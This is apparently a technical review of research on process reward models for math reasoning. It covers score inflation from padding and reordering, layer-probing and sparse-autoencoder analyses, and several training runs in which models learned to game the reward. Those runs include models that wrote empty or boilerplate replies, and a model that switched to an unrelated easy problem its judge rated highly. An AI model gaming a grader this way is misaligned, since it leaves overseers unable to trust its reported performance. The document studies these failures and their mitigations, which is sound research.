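The 10% threshold is relative, which makes the share hard to interpret. A rise from 0.020 to 0.023 counts, but a score above 0.91 can never count because it would have to exceed 1. The share also doesn't reflect how many scores fall. After restatements, 22.4% of the scores from Math-Shepherd, an early open PRM trained on automatic labels, rose by more than 10%, although its average score fell by 0.027. Any edit that changes the scores at random will produce some rises of this size, so the share would be more informative alongside the share of scores that fell by more than 10%.

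### Results for each PRM

Each cell gives the loss of correlation, followed by the share of traces whose score rose by more than 10%. The last row is for a general model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used as a judge.

| Detector | Correlation before | Restatements | Reordering | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 / 22.4% | 0.152 / 32.8% | 0.011 / 6.5% |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089 / 47.6% | 0.035 / 21.5% | 0.015 / 13.9% |
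| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 / 1.9% | −0.014 / 1.4% | 0.002 / 2.8% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 / 11.8% | 0.115 / 30.2% | 0.020 / 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 / 38.8% | 0.049 / 15.1% | 0.010 / 8.1% |
| Llama judge | 0.340 | 0.010 / – | 0.014 / – | 0.006 / – |

Restatements lowered the correlation most for Qwen and DeepSeek, and reordering lowered it most for Skywork. For Math-Shepherd, the two results are too close to separate because their margins of error overlap (0.128 ± 0.023 and 0.152 ± 0.038). RLHFlow's correlation rose slightly under both, but it started at only 0.100, so it had little room to fall.

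Confident wording lowered no PRM's correlation by more than 0.020, even though every step in the trace received a confident phrase. The figures give little support to the claim in Shihab and colleagues' abstract that these phrases distort the PRMs' calibration, except perhaps for the 13.9% of Qwen's scores that rose.

The judge looks the most stable, but its prompt allowed only two scores, 1.0 for a trace with no errors and 0.0 for any other. A small effect usually leaves a score like this unchanged but always changes a PRM's decimal score.

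Shihab and colleagues also ran two random edits as controls, to check that the PRMs weren't just reacting to unfamiliar text. Inserting neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012, about a tenth of the drop caused by the restatements. They call this statistically insignificant, although their stated margin of ±0.005 excludes zero. The other control shuffled the steps without regard to which depended on which, but they report no result for it. That result would help to explain the reordering figures. If a random shuffle lowered the correlation no more than a reordering that respected the dependencies, the PRM would be reacting to position and not to the logic.

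### Which models the experiment tested

The paper lists a checkpoint (a specific released version of a model) for each PRM, but some of the names don't identify a specific model. Qwen published its PRM under the exact name given. For Skywork, the paper names an 8B PRM, but Skywork's model card lists only 1.5B and 7B PRMs, and the 8B model in that series is a chat model. The RLHFlow entry is a shortened name that fits two public RLHFlow models, one trained on its Deepseek-PRM-Data and another called *Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data*. The reference list points to the first.

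The results also depend on how the software reads the scores. When two of the same researchers, Shihab and Afrin (2026), later tried to test Skywork for *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, their program failed to find its step scores and returned zero for every trace. They rightly discarded that run, because constant zeros look just like perfect robustness. The Skywork scores in the earlier experiment can't have been constant, since they correlated with correctness.

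RLHFlow's starting correlation of 0.100 is more suspicious. In Skywork's evaluation, using the Deepseek-data version of this PRM to choose the best of 64 solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 49.7% for a single answer to 56.1%. A PRM that useful should probably have a correlation with correctness above 0.100, so the near-zero effects in its row may reflect the set-up more than the model.

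### When padding raises an average

All five PRMs in the experiment scored a trace by the mean of its step scores, and the effect of padding on a mean is simple arithmetic. Suppose a trace has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m restatements with an average score of u. The total is then kr + mu over k + m steps, so the mean changes by

(kr + mu) / (k + m) − r = m / (k + m) × (u − r).

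Because m / (k + m) is always positive, padding raises the mean only if its average score, u, is greater than the trace's own average, r. Four steps averaging 0.5 plus four restatements averaging 0.8 give a mean of (2.0 + 3.2) / 8 = 0.65. If the restatements averaged 0.4, they would lower the mean to 0.45.

This assumes that the original steps keep their scores, which is guaranteed only when the padding comes at the end. A PRM scores each step with all the earlier text as input, so a restatement in the middle can also change the scores of later steps.

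Under this formula, weak traces gain most. Padding that scores 0.8 and doubles the length raises a trace scoring 0.5 to 0.65, but one scoring 0.7 only to 0.75. The first rise is 30% and the second 7%, so only the first counts as inflated. A similar effect may explain Qwen's 47.6%. If Qwen gave most of the correct traces more than 0.91, the inflated scores must have come largely from wrong ones.

If every trace got the same proportion of padding and all the padding scored 0.8, the correlation wouldn't change, because the new scores would be a linear function of the old ones. Qwen's loss of 0.089 must therefore come from differences between traces, such as how much padding each one received relative to its length, or from changes in the scores of the original steps. Length seems to matter, since the loss was 0.108 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems with shorter solutions. Shihab and colleagues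 point out that the same padding makes up a larger share of a short trace.

Shihab and Afrin then searched for padding that would make a wrong answer outscore a right one. They started from correct GSM8K solutions to 107 problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and tried 45 edited versions of each. On Qwen's mean score, at least one edited version beat the correct original for about 17% of the problems. The largest gain was 0.294, though for half of those problems no gain exceeded 0.05. The successful edits mostly added fluent "verification" steps around the wrong answer, which spread its low score over more steps.

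The added text didn't need to be deceptive. In a control run, all 47 successful edits added meaningless filler or restated the goal. Edits that altered a number, dropped a step or swapped two operands never succeeded. Confident wording did no better than in the earlier experiment. In a separate run on half of the problems, the search also tried confident conclusions and authoritative mathematical language, but all 20 successes came from the verification padding.

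Taking the minimum step score removes most of the problem, since steps added at the end can't raise it. With the minimum, only one edit to the GSM8K solutions succeeded, compared with 44 for the mean. On the harder MATH-500 problems, 19 edits succeeded, but none raised the score by more than 0.020, while the mean allowed gains of up to 0.232. An edit can still raise the minimum by rewriting the lowest-scoring step, and a wrong solution will still get a high minimum if the PRM scores every step highly.

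The results also depend on the PRM. RLHFlow's scores rose by at most 0.005 in the same search, which is consistent with the 1.9% in the table. Math-Shepherd's average score fell after restatements were added, so it probably scored the added steps lower than the others.

Language-model judges can also undervalue verification steps. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's ratings of single steps with expert labels. GPT-5-mini accepted verification steps 11.9 percentage points less often than the experts did, and it became stricter towards the end of a trace. A solution padded with late checks could easily lose marks from such a judge.

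Padding can also appear without anyone planning it. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training a model with a reward in which the average step score counted for 40%. In one example, the solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training because the model split simple additions into several steps. A different reward, which divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, led the model to put whole solutions into a single step.

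### How reordering could weaken a correlation

Reordering adds no steps, so Shihab and colleagues model it as noise. Let the new score be S′ = S + η, where η averages zero and is unrelated both to the old score and to correctness. The covariance between score and correctness then stays the same, because η contributes nothing to it. The variance of the score grows from σ_S² to σ_S² + σ_η². Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, the new one is

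ρ(S′, Y) = ρ(S, Y) × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²).

Adding noise with the same standard deviation as the score (σ_η = σ_S) multiplies the correlation by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Math-Shepherd's correlation would fall from 0.381 to about 0.27.

The observed correlation after reordering was lower still, at 0.229. Noise alone would produce this only if σ_η were about 1.33 times σ_S. The difference between the scores of two randomly chosen traces has a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41) times σ_S. So reordering the steps would have to change a trace's score almost as much as replacing it with a randomly chosen trace, which is hard to believe.

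Another possible explanation is that reordering raises the scores of wrong traces, which drift upwards in Shihab and colleagues' plot while the scores of correct traces stay roughly the same. The researchers say the noise formula predicts exactly this pattern, but the pattern contradicts the formula's assumption that score changes are unrelated to correctness. The average rise of 0.021 would fit the plot if, for example, half the traces were wrong and only their scores rose, by about 0.04 on average.

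The invalid reorderings account for a smaller part of the drop. A perfect checker would give 1 to every sound trace and 0 to every unsound one. If half the traces are correct and reordering breaks 11.3% of those, the checker's correlation with the labels drops from 1 to about 0.89. A proportional drop for a PRM that starts at 0.381 would be about 0.04 of the 0.152 it lost.

Some of the remaining loss may come from averaging the step scores rather than from the PRM itself. Skywork's and Math-Shepherd's step scores both estimate the chance of eventual success, so they should change when the decisive step arrives. In an invented example, the scores might be 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 if that step comes first and 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 if it comes last. Both traces end at 0.9, but their means are 0.87 and 0.67. Averaging therefore makes a trace's score depend on step order even when each estimate is reasonable, and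 reordering affected these two PRMs most. Scoring the same traces by their last step would show how much of the loss remains without averaging.

### Why rewording looked harmless

Tiwari and colleagues found average changes of at most 0.04 after rewording. This is consistent with the result for putting "clearly" in front of a step, which also changes only the wording inside the step and had almost no effect on the correlation. The large losses, such as Qwen's 47.6%, came from adding and moving whole steps. Tiwari and colleagues didn't try either and reordered text only within a single step.

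Tiwari and colleagues also combined step scores differently, without using the mean for either PRM. The mean is a realistic choice for some PRMs, since Skywork averages step scores when it evaluates its models. The minimum suits Qwen better, and a user who takes the minimum should see far less inflation from padding than 47.6%.

The relative threshold accounts for some of the remaining gap. An edit that moves a score from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as a rise of over 10%, but a shift of 0.02 would barely show in Tiwari and colleagues' averages. The experiment probably had many low scores, because half of the traces were deliberately spoiled.

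In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened individual steps by duplicating text or by having the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them more verbosely, and report that the longer versions consistently scored higher. This conflicts with Tiwari and colleagues' result, in which longer versions scored slightly lower on average. The two teams may have tested PRMs that respond differently to length, or the amount of added text may matter, since repeating a step is a cruder change than adding a sentence of explanation. *CoLD* plots scores against length without giving an average change, so it is hard to tell how large the disagreement is.

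## A model trained to please a process reward model

Researchers or a search program produced the rewordings and padding in the earlier experiments, but training can produce high-scoring text without anyone designing it. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a process reward model's score as its only reward. The score rose steeply, but the trained model still got almost every problem wrong.

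### High reward and almost no right answers

The training problems came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition with 30 problems a year. The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO turns each answer's reward r_i into an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

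Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Training against Skywork-1.5B, the smaller Skywork PRM, raised the mean reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With the 7B Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had stopped attempting the problems and only wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." In a separate attack on eight flawed solutions, optimised strings full of connectives such as "Therefore" raised Skywork-1.5B's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, but barely changed Skywork-7B's and lowered Qwen's.

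Skywork's score estimates success, and at most 4% of the solutions are right, so the score should average no more than about 0.04. A reward of 0.8 is roughly twenty times too high, which is a serious failure of the PRM, whatever the cause.

The flat accuracy is weaker evidence for the claim, made by Tiwari and colleagues in a summary for the ICML conference, that the model learns to game the grader instead of reasoning better. The model could solve hardly any of the problems to begin with, so it may never have been able to learn to reason better. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how training generally improves whatever else earns reward, such as formatting, when a model can't yet find correct answers.

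Tiwari and colleagues don't report a second run that rewarded correct answers, which would have been a useful comparison. Accuracy might have stayed near zero in that run too, because when every answer in a group is wrong, each gets a reward of 0 and GRPO has no differences to learn from.

### How much of the gain was style

The researchers reworded the model's answers to AIME 2025 problems, which it hadn't seen in training, to find out what it had learned from Skywork-1.5B. They reasoned that rewording would remove any gain that came from style and leave the rest.

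| Answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| From the untrained model | 0.246 |
| From the trained model | 0.641 |
| From the trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content.

Calling 57% of the gain "content" is generous. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so very little of the gain can reflect correct solutions. Some of the 57% may also be style, because rewording a solution mostly preserves its length and layout. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained model's answers as elaborate but flawed, and an elaborate answer probably still looks elaborate after rewording. If so, the 43% attributed to style is an underestimate.

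The figure could also be too high, because the experiment lacks a control. The calculation assumes that rewording would leave the untrained model's score at 0.246, but Tiwari and colleagues report no score for reworded answers from that model. If rewording lowers the untrained model's score by d, the share of the gain that disappears with rewording is

(0.169 − d) / 0.395.

The result depends heavily on d:

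| Effect of rewording on the untrained model's score | Share of the gain due to style |
|---|---|
| Rises by 0.05 | 55% |
| No change | 43% |
| Falls by 0.02 | 38% |
| Falls by 26%, like the trained model's | 26% |
| Falls by 0.10 | 17% |

A rise is possible because GPT-4o, which reworded the text in the earlier tests, writes better than a 1.5B model. The average fall for Skywork-7B in those tests was 0.02, but nobody has published the same figure for Skywork-1.5B. A smaller PRM might react more strongly to rewording, whoever wrote the text.

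Training still seems likely to have added some wording that Skywork-1.5B favours, since the drop of 0.169 is about eight times the larger PRM's average drop. But the 43% figure is too precise for a result from one small PRM and one year's competition problems, with no margin of error. The researchers would also have learned little about the Qwen PRM from the test, because the model's single sentence contained no reasoning to preserve.

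### Replies with almost nothing in them

That sentence contains no error, and the minimum step score of a one-step reply is that step's score, so the Qwen PRM's perfect score for it has little to do with style. A PRM that detected wrong steps perfectly but checked nothing else would also give it full marks. The reward did not include a check that the reply answered the question.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues had already reported a similar collapse in *Stop Summation* (2025), using a PRM they had trained on human step labels. Their models ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The researchers point out that the PRM scores each step without information about whether more will follow. An empty reply isn't fluent mathematics either, so this failure doesn't fit the description of PRMs as fluency detectors.

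How soon training collapses depends on how it combines the scores for individual reasoning steps. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the scores, training collapsed at training step 25. Reasoning steps that talked about the problem scored higher than attempts to solve it, and summing the scores widened this gap, so the model learned to think aloud without solving anything. Rewarding the lowest score instead delayed the collapse until about training step 270.

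*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* repeats this experiment with 14B PRMs and three runs for most combinations of model and reward. When the reward came from a PRM trained on human labels, all three models ended up giving empty or very short replies, which scored about 0.65. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached this point in fewer than 50 steps. The unsupervised PRM was trained on the same solutions, with a language model's own judgements in place of the human labels. Both Qwen2.5-Math models trained against it for the full 532 steps with no sign of collapse.

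Even the unsupervised PRM eventually failed with the general model Qwen2.5-7B. From about training step 100, that model wrote one correct opening step and stopped. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it stated only the two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and the PRM scored this at 0.99.

To explain the difference, the researchers trained another PRM by the standard method but with labels from the unsupervised PRM. When this PRM provided the reward, Qwen2.5-7B no longer gave empty replies and instead put its whole solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to influence which weakness a model exploits more than the training method does, although this is a single test with one model.

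### Larger models and answer checks

Training on a PRM's score can also raise accuracy instead of leaving it near zero. Cheng and colleagues used about 8,000 problems from the MATH data set, which their models could often solve. With only the PRM's score as reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 48.3%, the same as when the reward came from checking answers. (The paper gives 49.3% for the PRM, but the five scores average 48.3%.) The 1.5B version's average rose from 33.5% to 40.3%. So a model as small as Tiwari and colleagues' can improve under a PRM's score, at least if it specialises in mathematics and trains on problems it can often solve.

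These figures come from the best version saved during each run, so they leave out any later collapse. In practice, someone would need correct answers to know when to stop training.

In one training run in *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B compared each of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions with a reference solution and gave it a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1. Qwen's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose from 32.8% to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. Its replies then grew much longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward went on to reach 1.0.

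One of Tan and colleagues' test problems asks for every positive integer n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1. In all three attempts, the collapsed model began sensibly, then switched to an unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved t − 2 = 0 and gave the answer 2. The right answer is n = 1. The exercise was short and tidy, and every step was correct. Tan and colleagues think the model had memorised it as text the judge would rate highly. This is closer to a style shortcut than the empty replies are, because the judge was evidently still giving top marks to replies that solved a different problem, even though it had the original problem and the reference solution.

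Several teams added a check of the final answer to the reward, with mixed results. Cheng and colleagues added one for 10% of their problems. Training then stayed stable, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average of 53.3%, though one benchmark, AMC23, accounted for 4.5 of the 5 extra points. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, checking the same share of problems did not prevent the collapse with the PRM trained on human labels, and in one case the collapse came earlier.

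Tan and colleagues avoided the collapse by checking the answer to every problem and multiplying the judge's score by the result, so a wrong or missing answer scored zero. If the check were added instead, an empty reply that the judge scored at 0.65 would keep that score. With multiplication, accuracy peaked at 46.7%, only slightly above the 46.3% from the answer check alone. It reached 51.3% when Tan and colleagues used the judge only to rank correct answers against each other.

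A fixed mixture of the two rewards can also fail outside mathematics. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents that edit video. When the experimenters added a judge's score for each turn to the score for the finished video, 44.1% of the agents' runs were cut off before they finished, compared with 0.3% when only the finished video counted. Reducing the weight of the judge's score to zero early in training largely solved the problem.

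The clearest counter-example is *ScalePRM*, which used no correct answers in the reward. Its 14B PRM writes out a check of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these verdicts gave it an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers. To receive any reward, a reply also needed exactly one boxed answer with no text after it, which rules out empty replies and makes it harder to add a second, easier problem.

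Rewarding individual steps is not in itself the problem. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5B model on grade-school problems and rewarded it using a program that compared each step with a reference calculation. Accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% when they rewarded only the final answer. Confident prose can't satisfy this check, because the numbers have to match. But the reasoning became messier. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the traces were logically well formed, compared with 40% under the final-answer reward, even though the abstract claims an improvement.

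### Why training exposes what static tests miss

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* shows that two PRMs can perform alike in a static test but differently in training. Its two PRMs share a base model and a set of solutions. When used to choose the best of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, they reached average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%. When each served as the only reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed within 50 steps with one and lasted to the end with the other. The selection test couldn't have predicted this, because a competent model rarely produces an empty reply as one of its eight solutions.

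*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that people test reward models on the kind of text models produce before training, and training then moves the model towards text that was rare or absent in the test. Tan and colleagues' judge agreed with human graders on 91.2% of 500 replies from the untrained model. For the longest quarter of the replies with correct answers, which averaged about 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words), agreement was still 94.0%. The collapsed model's replies ran to about 6,500 tokens, far outside the range the graders had checked.

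A formula that *CriticHack* (2026) applies to robot training shows how quickly a rare output can take over. Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training runs to its theoretical optimum, the new probability of an output y is proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where p₀ is its original probability, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

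Suppose that ordinary replies score 0.3, and that one reply in 10,000 is empty and scores 1.0. A test on 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of containing no empty ones. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.05, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of an empty reply by exp(0.7 / 0.05), or about 1.2 million, so more than 99% of replies end up empty. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but it still makes empty replies more common.

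GRPO can also magnify small preferences for style because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.24 get exactly the same advantages as four with scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50. So if a group's answers are otherwise equally good, a difference of 0.04, the largest average shift in the restyling tests, rewards the favoured style as strongly as a much larger difference would. Training can repeat this reward at every step. Rewording the model's answers at regular intervals, starting before training, would show whether the style component grows.

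## A process reward model applied to a new style of reasoning

The text that a PRM scores can become less like its training data even when nobody trains a model against the PRM, because newer models write differently. Reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, produce traces full of false starts, rechecks and remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?" Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used the Qwen PRM to guide seven models. It helped the four standard mathematics models but mostly failed to help the three reasoning models. The researchers conclude that the PRM responds to formatting instead of mathematics. Their evidence is weaker than they suggest, partly because reasoning traces also differ from ordinary solutions in substance.

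### Choosing the best of five steps

In the experiment, a model writes five candidates for its next step, each ending at the next blank line. The PRM scores them, and the model adds the highest-scoring one to the trace and continues from there. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the PRM. The figure in brackets is the share of problems that the model solved at least once in four unguided attempts.

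| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 (42) | 66 → 68.8 (72) | 24 → 25.1 (33) |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 (31) | 40 → 54.6 (58) | 11 → 16.2 (22) |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 (33) | 43 → 52.2 (60) | 10 → 14.7 (20) |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 (22) | 36 → 48.0 (53) | 11 → 19.5 (20) |
| *Reasoning* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 (32) | 54 → 49.4 (65) | 15 → 14.0 (24) |
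| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 (56) | 74 → 72.8 (75) | 34 → 29.8 (39) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 (55) | 72 → 70.0 (78) | 15 → 14.3 (21) |

Dontsov and colleagues report relative gains of 70% or more for some standard models and losses of up to 14% for reasoning models. They suspect that the thinking style itself caused the losses, because DeepSeekMath gained even though its developers had used reinforcement learning.

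One result contradicts the main claim. The distilled Llama model rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, a relative gain of 73%. This is the only one of the 21 guided results that exceeds the figure in brackets, so it may be a misprint. The other eight results for reasoning models are losses, mostly small. On 500 problems, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a drop of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance. Eight drops out of nine are harder to explain that way.

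Qwen3-8B had almost no room to improve on MATH500, where four attempts solved only one percentage point more than one attempt. That could explain the lack of a gain, but not a loss. Picking steps at random should leave accuracy unchanged, so a real loss means that the PRM's choices were worse than random or that something in the set-up lowered accuracy.

The set-up looks suspicious because the reasoning models started from such low accuracies. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.6% on MATH500 for a 7B model from the same distilled DeepSeek series after some further training, compared with 54% here. A limit on output length could produce such low accuracies by cutting traces off before they reached an answer. If so, a PRM that favoured slower progress would lower accuracy without misjudging any mathematics. For example, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues' PRM scored talk about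 a problem above attempts to solve it, and a selector that did the same would favour talk at every step of a long trace.

Familiar style alone doesn't explain the results for the standard models either. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained the Qwen PRM only on solutions by Qwen's own Math-Instruct models, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have benefited most, but its average gain of 3.4 points was the smallest of the four. The PRM is probably better at mathematics than the other three, so it can help them more. It may not be strong enough at mathematics to help Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-20B much, whatever their style. This doesn't explain the result for the distilled Llama model, which started below Qwen2.5-Math-7B on every benchmark and still lost accuracy on two of them.

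### Predicting the score from early layers

To study how the PRM computes its scores, Dontsov and colleagues took 12,000 steps from each model and recorded the PRM's hidden states at every layer. They fitted linear regressions, each predicting the final score from a single layer. R² measures how much of the variation in scores a regression predicts on steps that weren't used to fit it. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than always guessing the average score.

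For standard models, R² started near zero and peaked only in the second half of the network. For reasoning models, it was above 0.6 from the second layer and kept rising. A network can do little processing of a step's meaning by its second layer, so the researchers infer that the PRM scores reasoning traces by shallow pattern matching.

However, a regression can predict a score from a feature that the PRM doesn't use. The continued rise in R² also suggests that later layers contribute something. Because each regression covers the steps of one model, a habit common to all of that model's steps can't explain the result. The early layers must encode something that varies from step to step, which might be a legitimate cue. For instance, a step that begins "Wait, no" often follows a mistake.

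The high R² may also come partly from how the researchers split the data. They divided the steps 5:1 into training and test sets, but the paper doesn't say whether steps from the same trace stayed together. Suppose a standard solution has 10 steps and a reasoning trace has 200. Then 12,000 steps would come from 1,200 standard solutions but only 60 reasoning traces. With so few traces, a regression could learn which problems go with low scores and use this on test steps from the same traces. Testing only on problems absent from the training set would rule this out.

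### Fifty features of reasoning traces

The regressions don't reveal what the PRM picks up, so Dontsov and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders. A language model seems to represent many more concepts than it has numbers in a hidden state, which means that most concepts are spread over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Its encoder turns the hidden state x into a much longer list y in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. The standard training objective is to minimise

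‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|y_i|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call each entry of y a feature and interpret it by looking at the text where it is most active. Dontsov and colleagues used a variant that directly fixes the number of active features at 60 out of 32,768. They focused on layer 15 of 28, where the reconstruction captured 73% of the variance.

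They then looked for features that are more active on reasoning traces. If a_R and a_S are a feature's average activations per token on reasoning and standard traces, its preference score is essentially

a_R / (a_R + a_S).

A feature scores 0.5 if it is equally active on both, and a score above 0.7 means it is at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning traces. Fifty features consistently passed this threshold. Three respond to mathematical expressions and terms, such as "remainder" and "slope", and seven to the structure of mathematical writing. The other 40 respond to whitespace, Unicode characters, punctuation and similar details. The researchers conclude from this that the PRM "has primarily learned to detect stylistic signatures".

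That doesn't follow, because the search never used the PRM's scores. It selected features that distinguish the two kinds of trace, which are formatted differently. Any model that processes them will represent that difference somewhere, so the same search in a perfect checker might find the same 40 features. The conclusion requires evidence that these features change the score. One could test this by setting a feature to zero, rebuilding the hidden state, running the rest of the PRM and comparing the scores. Dontsov and colleagues didn't switch off any of the 50, though a method called Causal Reward Adjustment does edit such features.

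The 80% figure is also less certain than it looks. The category of Unicode characters includes mathematical symbols and Greek letters, which are arguably content. The paper prints sample text for three of the mathematical features but only describes the other 40, although the researchers have released the autoencoders. Their validation isn't fully independent either. They compared 9 sets of reasoning traces (three models on three benchmarks) with 12 sets of standard ones and held back 36 of the resulting 108 pairs for validation, but those 36 almost certainly reuse text from the other 72.

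By the researchers' formula, a feature that scores below 0.1 is either inactive or at least nine times as active on standard traces as on the other kind. They also report that 99% of features score below 0.1, and they set these aside as barely able to tell the two kinds of trace apart. If many of these features are active, most of the features that separate the two styles went unexamined.

### Mistakes that the trace later repairs

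Self-correction could be a problem even for a PRM whose scores are unaffected by style. In an example in the paper's appendix, the distilled Llama model computes 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. It first proposes (−1)^(n+1) × (n + 1)/2 as the sum of the first n terms. It then tests n = 2, gets −3/2 instead of −1, drops the formula and eventually reaches the correct answer, −50.

The suggested formula is wrong and deserves a low score, but it is less clear how to score the steps after it. Step labeling usually treats the first error as final. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues deleted every step after the first error from their training data to avoid confusing the model, so the Qwen PRM probably saw few, if any, examples of a later step correcting an error.

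Labels based on counting successful completions have the opposite problem, because a wrong step gets credit whenever a completion recovers from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find the completions that succeed only by revising the step, so that they no longer count in the step's favour.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether corrected mistakes mislead process reward models (PRMs). They collected solutions with right answers, some free of errors and others with mistakes corrected later, and recorded how often each PRM accepted them.

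| PRM | Error-free | Self-correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

Repairs clearly matter for Skywork and Math-Shepherd, but the Qwen PRM, which Dontsov and colleagues used in their experiment, lost only 10 points. That may be because it accepts almost everything in long traces. In a separate test on single steps, it accepted 97.2% of the correct steps, but only 63.4% of the steps it accepted were correct. For another PRM, which accepted 99.4% of the correct steps, the second figure was 61.3%, so Qwen was rejecting few of the wrong ones. When a PRM gives nearly all candidates a high score, small differences decide which of the five is selected, so even a slight preference for certain wording could matter.

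Long traces are hard for other detectors too. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people label the errors in 1,236 long traces. The Qwen PRM reached an F1 of 29.2, the best of six PRMs, while the best general model, GPT-4-turbo, reached 40.8. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on *ProcessBench* but only 19.9 on these traces. The two benchmarks calculate F1 differently, but a gap this large suggests that much of the difficulty doesn't come from PRMs or their training. The Qwen PRM did detect some errors in these traces, since the section it scored lowest contained an error about half the time.

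Self-correction can be only part of the explanation, because many rechecks repair nothing. He, Li and colleagues found that about 68% of the reflections in their traces were useless, and *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that most reflections leave the candidate answer unchanged. Even a recheck that only confirms a correct result is a kind of text that the Qwen PRM rarely saw in training.

### PRMs trained on long traces

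Yang and colleagues trained a 7B PRM on long traces with labels that continue past the first error. A step counts as wrong if it builds on a mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. They used this PRM to choose the best of 64 solutions from a model they had fine-tuned to write long traces, and scored 81.6% on MATH500, compared with 77.6% using the Qwen PRM.

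They also had the PRMs choose among eight candidates at every step, which is close to Dontsov and colleagues' method. The advantage shrank to 1.2 points (75.0% against 73.8%), and to one extra problem out of 30 on AIME 2024. Their results table doesn't include accuracy without a PRM, so it doesn't show whether step-by-step selection helped.

Labelling steps after the first error seems to have contributed little on MATH500. In a smaller comparison, using only the steps up to the first error lowered best-of-64 accuracy from 79.2% to 78.0%, and adding solutions to replace the lost labels restored it to 79.2%. On AIME 2024, the full labels did better by one or two problems. Even if familiarity with long traces matters more than labels for repairs, that wouldn't show whether style was the obstacle, because these traces expose a PRM to both the new style and the new way of reasoning.

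The older PRM can still be useful on reasoning traces. Yang and colleagues had several PRMs choose among ten solutions to each AIME problem, all from a small distilled DeepSeek model. At most two of the ten were correct, so a random choice would be right at most 20% of the time. The Qwen PRM chose a correct solution for 37% or 33% of the problems, depending on how the researchers divided the traces into steps, and their own PRM did so for 53% or 50%. Zou and colleagues trained a 7B distilled DeepSeek model using the Qwen PRM's score together with a check of the final answer. Accuracy was higher on all four benchmarks than with the answer check alone, for example 92.8% against 89.6% on MATH500. With their own PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM, accuracy on MATH500 rose to 94.8%.

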